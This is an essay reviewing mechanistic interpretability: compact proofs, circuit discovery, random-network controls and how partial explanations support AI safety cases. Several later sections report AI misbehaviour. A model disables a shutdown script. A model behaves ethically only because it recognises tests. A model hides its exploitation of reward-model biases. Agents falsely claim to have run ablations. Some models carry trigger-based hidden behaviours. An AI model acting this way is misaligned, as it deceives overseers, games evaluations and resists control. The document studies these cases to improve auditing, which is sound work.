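The table of sums for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits (log₂ 113) to specify, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. A single formula, the remainder of a + b after division by 113, can replace the whole table.

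With 1,500 athletes and three equally common sports, the list of athletes' sports in Google DeepMind's study takes 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits. If the sports are arbitrary, a formula is unlikely to shorten the list by much. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than 10 bits shorter. Each description can stand for only one list, so fewer than one list in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

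Real sports aren't completely arbitrary, since a name hints at a player's nationality or age. Tolerating mistakes also shortens the list, but less than one might expect. Information theory gives the minimum length of a description that may be wrong about a share D of the athletes:

bits per athlete = log₂ 3 − H(D) − D

where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. If one answer in ten may be wrong, the minimum is about 1.02 bits per athlete, or roughly 1,500 bits in total. The length still grows in proportion to the number of athletes, whereas the formula for addition hardly grows with the size of the table.

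This minimum applies to an explanation that predicts all the answers, and an explanation of one answer can be much shorter. Even when a task has a short formula, the network may not have a short explanation, because it may have memorised the answers.

Most domains combine rules with lists of individual facts. Python's grammar is fairly short, but a model also has to memorise the names of thousands of library functions. Instruction following is harder to classify, because nobody has written down the rule that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers.

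### What would explain a store of facts

A good explanation of a fact store would have a short description of the mechanism and a long list of the facts. The description would cover how the model turns a name into a pattern of activity, how the weights connect that pattern to an attribute, and how later heads read the result. Researchers could test the description by using it to predict things that aren't on the list, such as the model's answer for an invented name, or which other athletes an edit to one athlete's facts would affect.

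Google DeepMind's team already had the list, so its length can't be why they failed. They couldn't explain how the weights implement it. That explanation could itself require a list, if the random starting weights largely determine which neurons help with which athletes. With 50,000 neurons and 1,500 athletes, there are 75 million pairs. Nobody has shown that the arrangement is this arbitrary, and someone may still find a rule for it.

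Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their optimism about interpretability on a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. The conjecture doesn't cover memorised answers. They also point out that compression alone isn't enough to explain something, since a zip file may be no easier to understand than the original. Similarly, a small network's training script and random seed can reproduce every weight without explaining what any of them does.

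### Proofs about a small transformer

A correct explanation should make it easier to prove how well a model performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into the output.

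Each proof combines a calculation on a model's weights with an argument that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. If the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the proof has to assume that this part lowers accuracy as much as possible.

The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 17, 60, 3, 25, it checks inputs made from 60, 25 and either 17 or 3. A model that gets all of these right must also get the original input right, because of how attention averages its inputs. Even shorter proofs avoid checking every set of three numbers.

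| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every set of three | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Avoid checking every set of three, without separating averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

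Separating out averages doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, −y and y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The total can never fall below −0.1. A proof that bounds each part separately gives −10.1, because it allows y to be 10 in the first part and 0 in the second. If the proof first moves the average effect of y from the second part to the first, the two cancel and the bound is −0.1. The researchers knew where to do this because they knew which parts of the model barely varied.

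Guarantees also tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely, even among proofs of equal length. This supports using proofs to grade explanations, although a loose guarantee may reflect a clumsy proof rather than a poor explanation.

### Noise with no pattern

Short proofs failed when small errors had no known pattern. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and one component of the product is about 620 times as large as the next. Replacing the product with that component causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy guarantee was useless.

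If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 100, but 10,000 in the worst case. To exclude the worst case, a proof needs either a reason why the errors cancel or a check of the errors themselves, which makes the proof long. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers.

Later work has applied the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine operations such as the rotations of a solid. Researchers had already proposed competing explanations of these networks, and the paper's explanation produced shorter proofs with tighter guarantees than the earlier ones. Comparing proofs is a more objective way to choose between explanations than judging which sounds better.

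Even the field's best-explained network, which performs modular addition, was less completely explained than it first seemed. Nanda and colleagues had shown what the MLP produces but not how its neurons compute it, and Zhong and colleagues had described one network's MLP by listing its results for every input, which compresses nothing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the MLP as computing a numerical integral, in which many neurons each contribute a small piece of a sum.

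### Estimates instead of guarantees

An explanation can be useful without excluding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, now looks for methods that estimate a network's average performance from its structure instead of proving a minimum. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a wide network with random weights without running it, and more accurately than by sampling inputs. Weights with no pattern are therefore not always an obstacle, because statistics can describe their combined effect without listing them. But *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists very deep networks, narrow networks and trained networks as open problems.

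ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models released in January 2026, shows how hard it can be to explain trained networks. Several of the models were trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons.

ARC measures an explanation by its "surprise", in bits. Each coincidence in the weights that the explanation relies on but doesn't explain adds k bits if its probability is 1 in 2ᵏ. Any remaining gap between the estimated and actual accuracy also adds bits. For a 10-parameter model, ARC checked the signs and sizes of weights (14 bits), compared four pairs of coefficients (4 bits) and found that two other pairs were equal to about one part in 2,048 (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to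 the weights. This model plausibly meets that standard, and the explanation predicts its error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

ARC also believed that it more or less understood a 32-parameter model, but not a 432-parameter model that is 95.3% accurate on sequences of ten numbers. The researchers worked out that some neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out, and they used that idea to build a better model by hand. But most of the remaining neurons had dense connections, and the researchers could not match these neurons to the hand-built design.

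The task has a short description, so a long list of facts can't be what makes the network hard to explain. This suggests that training can produce a network that is much harder to explain than its task. But ARC's standard is much stricter than those in the case studies of language models, and by a looser standard the 432-parameter model is already partly explained.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

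Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that deciding whether an MLP contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on a single input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that they believe is harder still.

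Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks, and so is finding one close to the smallest size. However, Adolfi and colleagues found an efficient way to search for a weaker kind of circuit, called quasi-minimal. It reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but may also contain many that aren't. They argue that common search methods, which delete one component at a time, are suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

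Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network that illustrates the problem. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1. Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so its output is always x₂. A search that deletes one component at a time will remove component 6 and then stop, because removing any other single component changes the output. It keeps five components, although component 1 alone would be enough.

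These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Many NP-complete problems have solvers that work well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for the single-input version of the search. They still think the evidence so far, including the inconsistent results of existing methods, counts against trained networks being easy in general. That seems fair overall, but some behaviours, such as subject-verb agreement, are clearly manageable. The proofs also don't settle whether it is easier to find a circuit that only approximately reproduces the output, which is usually all researchers want. Because the proofs apply to MLPs whatever the task, they give no reason to expect one domain to be harder than another.

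### Several explanations of one network

Components 2 and 4 of the toy network are also enough to reproduce its answer. One outputs x₁ and the other indicates whether x₂ differs from it, so together they determine x₂. An explanation based on component 1 describes copying x₂, while one based on components 2 and 4 describes a calculation that never copies x₂ directly. Both explanations predict every output, and neither circuit contains an unnecessary component.

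Méloux and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability and cite exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. They distinguish two causes. In underspecification, the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and stricter rules about what counts as an explanation can help. In overdetermination, the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so researchers need more targeted interventions. More examples of the same kind won't help if the competing explanations predict the same results for them.

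The evidence is less clear in larger networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the examples that represent a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits for copying text shared one mechanism, so different circuits don't necessarily mean incompatible explanations.

Factual recall may be especially prone to non-identifiability because several mechanisms contribute to one answer. However, no study has compared the number of competing explanations across domains.

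### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some appeared significant by chance. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, they found activity that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict whether it was positive to some extent. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations, but Méloux and colleagues say that in harder cases, effects can be well above chance and still no larger than those in a random network.

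*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores also fail to separate trained networks from random ones. Random weights can preserve much of the information in the words of a prompt, so a probe may read something that is really there. A high score can therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network learned, though this doesn't make every explanation of a trained network false.

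The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. For probes, Méloux and colleagues found that this control eliminated some false discoveries and made many effects look much smaller. They also suggest randomising only part of the network, or using a partly trained version, to find out where an effect comes from.

Comparisons between domains particularly need random-network controls, because the baseline score probably differs by domain. A random network may preserve enough of a prompt for a probe to detect an instruction to avoid commas. But it contains no facts about athletes, so a probe should do little better than guessing on athletes outside the probe's training data. The same probe score would then be stronger evidence of learned computation for factual recall than for instruction following.

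### Explanations too long for people

Length is less of a problem if a person doesn't have to read the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided that an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's behaviour. A computer could easily handle a list of a million facts, or 75 million pairs of neurons and athletes. It would still be hard for a computer to find the smallest circuits, or to find short proofs when errors have no pattern.

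AI systems doing research might also produce explanations that people don't have time to work out themselves. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that AI is likely to make progress on interpretability where a program can check the results. Compact proofs are a good example, since a computer can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it. A written account of why a model refused a request is much harder to check.

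*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they hadn't. The speaker argues that automating the research won't advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and that researchers still lack the tools to test AI evaluators. Until they have those tools, people could check a long explanation by using it to predict the effects of ablations, then running the ablations themselves.

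## What uneven coverage means for safety cases

A developer who wants to use an explanation to justify releasing a model must decide what the explanation is evidence for. Such a justification usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have adapted the idea.

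### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this coding assistant will not put hidden vulnerabilities into the company's software". The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that together imply it. It has to cover vulnerabilities the assistant might add by mistake, because an outsider tricked it, or because training gave it a tendency to do so. Evidence supports the smaller claims. Code review can limit the harm from mistakes, and tests with hostile prompts can show how easily outsiders trick the assistant. Tests are weaker evidence about a tendency from training, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so an explanation of its internal mechanism could help.

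*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. Later that year, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which outlined cases for hypothetical future models at a higher level of risk. One sketch relied on mechanistic interpretability, another on controls, and the third on an analysis of whether training would have given the model a reason to misbehave.

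The coverage an explanation needs depends on its role in the argument.

| Role of the explanation | Coverage needed |
|---|---|
| Show that a harmful mechanism is absent | Nearly everything the model does in the domain, on any input it might receive |
| Show why a good result will generalise | The mechanism behind the result, and any pathway that could replace it, on the inputs expected in use |
| Find the cause of a known fault | The pathway behind the fault, on inputs that trigger it |

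The explanation of the modular addition network comes close to the standard for absence because it covers every possible input. Compact proofs can meet that standard for some tiny models, but no explanation of a language model's behaviour across a whole domain comes close to it.

### Why an average cannot show absence

The following example is hypothetical, since nobody can yet measure coverage of a whole domain this way. Suppose coverage is the share of requests on which an explanation correctly predicts the model's response, including its response when researchers change its internal activity. Factual recall makes up 80% of an assistant's use, and coverage there is 90%. Open-ended instructions make up the other 20%, and coverage there is 30%. The average is

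0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78

A figure of 78% sounds fairly reassuring. But suppose open-ended instructions account for 95% of the expected harm, because they let the assistant act on a company's files, while most factual errors do little damage. Weighting coverage by harm instead of use gives

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.33

The choice of weights also affects which research looks worthwhile. Two improvements would each raise the average to 86%, but only one would reduce the risk much.

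| | Recall | Instructions | Weighted by use | Weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original explanation | 90% | 30% | 78% | 33.0% |
| Complete the account of recall | 100% | 30% | 86% | 33.5% |
| Improve the account of instructions | 90% | 70% | 86% | 71.0% |

Weighting by harm gives a better summary, but it can't show that a harmful mechanism is absent either. Suppose the assistant receives 10 million requests a month, of which 2 million are open-ended instructions, and a hidden mechanism sabotages one in 100,000 of those, or 20 a month. Even if coverage of instructions rose to 99%, 20,000 requests would still be unexplained, a thousand times as many as the mechanism affects.

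The unexplained requests are also unlikely to be a random sample. For example, attribution graphs failed to explain the malware request with scrambled spelling. Someone trying to misuse a model would choose unusual inputs, so coverage may be lowest on the inputs attackers use most.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate from the time of GPT-4, includes estimates of how much of a large model an explanation would have to cover. One participant put the threshold at about 99% of performance on ordinary text. They reasoned that GPT-2 Small, a far weaker model, already gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance when the baseline is a model with its activity fixed at the average. An explanation of 90% of GPT-4's performance could therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-2. By the same rough calculation, an explanation of less than 98% would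 perform only as well as GPT-3.5. A participant suggested a threshold of something like 99.9% for ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature in the model.

Another participant doubted that the threshold was so high. The differences that matter for safety may lie in a few places where the stronger model succeeds and the weaker one fails, and researchers could study those directly. Some of the missing performance may also come from the damage that ablation does, not from an unknown mechanism. Both objections are reasonable, but they support explaining particular abilities well. A high average is still not sufficient, because it doesn't show whether the explained part includes the dangerous abilities.

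### Disproving absence takes less

Partial coverage can be enough to refute a claim that something is absent from a model, since finding one surviving mechanism disproves it. For example, a developer might train a model to forget hacking knowledge and cite a near-chance test score as evidence that the knowledge is gone. The tests described earlier refuted that claim for 14 of 23 such models.

凤凰网 reports two ways in which the training hid the answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In others, the model seems to work out the answer partway through its layers and then suppresses it near the output. With two of the methods, removing a single direction from the model's activity raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from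 32–47% to 72–84%.

Deeb and Roger had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without examining internal activity. They retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. The internal evidence adds an account of how the knowledge stayed hidden, which could help developers design training that removes it.

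Failing to find hidden knowledge is much weaker evidence than finding it. The knowledge may be gone from the other nine models, or it may remain in a form that these tests don't detect.

### Whether good behaviour will continue outside the tests

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how internal evidence can undermine a good result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity that represented awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

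The researchers needed very little coverage for this, because they only had to find a direction that changed the outcome, not explain how the model recognises a test or chooses an ethical action. The result was enough to reject the 0% figure as a guide to ordinary use. It doesn't establish that the true rate is 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed its behaviour in other ways.

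A later audit, of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, used a method that puts internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activity vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. In the audit, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

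Training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the vector, not for describing it accurately to a person, so a description could be fluent but wrong. The researchers checked their audit findings with other methods, which makes those findings more credible, but an unchecked description would be poor evidence in a safety case.

In both audits, the internal evidence helped to reveal a problem. Supporting a good result would take much more evidence, because a developer would have to show that the mechanism behind the good behaviour doesn't depend on signs that the model is being tested, and that no other pathway takes over when those signs are missing. An explanation of the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's sparse model correctly predicted new mistakes, which suggests how such explanations could help, but the circuit performs one narrow task in a small model.

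### Tracing a known fault

Coverage matters least when researchers already know what has gone wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a deliberate fault. Researchers had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's replies during training. A reward model can, for example, overrate a particular habit. When asked, this version of Haiku avoided admitting that it exploited such biases.

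Lindsey and colleagues found features that represent biases in reward models. Suppressing them cut one of the unwanted behaviours from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour, but a quarter of it remained. The model's habit of recommending chocolate in recipes, mentioned earlier, depended mainly on a separate path. A single explanation for all the unwanted behaviours would have left out this difference.

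A drop from 48% to 12% is a success if the goal is to find a cause. A developer could use the result to look for the training data responsible, then retrain the model and test it again. But the same result wouldn't be enough to show that suppressing the features makes the model safe. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing what the training was supposed to produce, which they wouldn't have with a natural fault.

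Researchers can trace some faults without looking inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This method works only if the model writes down the reasoning that affects its actions.

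### Neurons as detectors

A safety case can also use internal signals to detect a behaviour without explaining it. For example, a developer might monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is producing harmful text, usually with a classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could do this without labels. They gave a Claude agent, or a simple similarity search, three kinds of information about each neuron: the passages that activate it most, an automated description of those passages, and the words that its output promotes. The agent or search then picked neurons that seemed relevant to the harm in question. These neurons usually fell between keyword searches and trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Steering the models with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

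A developer with plenty of labelled examples should therefore usually prefer a classifier. Neurons may be more useful for a harm that nobody has collected examples of, but without examples the developer couldn't directly measure how often the neurons miss it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had a similar problem. Google DeepMind's team expected classifiers built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar text better than ordinary classifiers, but found that they mostly didn't.

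Neurons did better in an audit of models with hidden behaviours. According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap used 68 small modifications of existing models, 58 of which introduced a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word. Claude Opus 5.5 investigated each of these 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, without knowing how it had been trained.

| Tools available to the auditor | Correct verdicts |
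|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that the extra training changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One of the models would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

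Passing such an audit would be useful evidence in a safety case, but far from a guarantee. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects 75% of these behaviours and raises no false alarms. The 900 clean models would pass, along with 25 models whose hidden behaviour the audit missed. Passing would therefore lower the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour from 10% to 2.7% (25 of 925). With a detection rate of 40%, the probability would fall only to 6.3%. Repeating the audit would help less if it tended to miss the same behaviours each time.

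The real benefit may be smaller. The researchers compared the neurons of each modified model with those of its original, and a small modification leaves far fewer changes to examine than the full training of a production model. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the verdicts, although it checked them against a description of what each model had been trained to do.

### What laboratories are trying to achieve

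In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe six approaches to mechanistic interpretability and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. The most important disagreement for safety cases is over whether researchers should still aim for complete understanding or use partial understanding to solve particular problems.

Complete understanding has an obvious attraction, because it would support claims of absence. Anthropic's interpretability team long made it their main goal.

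Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that they had given up this goal in favour of what they call pragmatic interpretability. They regard near-complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach, though they don't rule it out or think others should stop trying. One reason for the change was their experience with SAEs. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, but couldn't tell how useful a given reduction in error was. They now recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, and trying simple methods before complicated ones.

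Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He said he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough to provide the robust guarantees some people want.

The main objection to this approach is that it could select for the wrong research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers have to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement made the related point that nobody can predict how the most important scientific discoveries will prove useful. Google DeepMind's team accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think that too many already do. They also argue that a task can test understanding directly. For example,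 one group can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether another group can discover it.

Anthropic's team changed direction a year later. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was considering when it acted, and what in its situation led to the decision.

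Lindsey also expects a model's written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the simple method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown will work less often, and researchers will have to examine internal activity instead. This is a strong reason to improve internal monitoring soon, even with incomplete tools. Safety cases may also depend more on internal evidence before that evidence covers the domains that matter most.

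Researchers at Goodfire are more optimistic about the original goal. Cammarata argues that neurons are already readable in models with up to trillions of parameters, so researchers can have AI agents run large-scale experiments on a network directly, instead of first training a dictionary to untangle it. The small agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found supports the view that neurons can be a practical unit of explanation. If neuron descriptions were accurate everywhere, much of the coverage problem could be solved with more labour and compute.

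Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron activates, the more precisely they can describe what it does. Strong activations are a sensible place to start because they have most of the influence on later parts of the model. But a claim that something is absent from a model also has to cover rare combinations of weaker activations, where the descriptions are least precise. These results are a good reason to keep some research aimed at full understanding, but so far they don't change what a developer can claim in a safety case.

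### What a safety case should disclose

A safety case that relies on a mechanistic explanation should report coverage separately for each domain in which the model will work. An overall average is useful only alongside the figures behind it, with an estimate of how much each domain contributes to use and to potential harm. For each domain, the developer should disclose:

- The metric, the baseline and the type of ablation. Loss recovered should come with the equivalent loss of training compute.
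- How researchers chose the inputs, whether these included hostile or unusual requests, and how many they left out because the model gave a wrong answer.
- How many attempts at explanation failed in that domain, which Anthropic's one-quarter estimate for attribution graphs doesn't show.
- How much of the behaviour remains after researchers remove the mechanism they have identified.
- Where the unexplained activity lies, especially if it is concentrated on particular kinds of request.
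- How the same analysis scores on a network with random weights, and how simpler methods perform on the same task.
- Which version of the model the researchers examined, and whether people or AI systems judged the results.

A domain with no coverage figure should count as unexplained, however well researchers understand the others. Most of a coding agent's work would currently fall into this category, including how it interprets an open-ended request, chooses an algorithm and decides which actions it is allowed to take. The developer would need to base claims about those decisions mainly on behavioural tests, restrictions on what the agent can do, and monitoring with a measured rate of missed cases.
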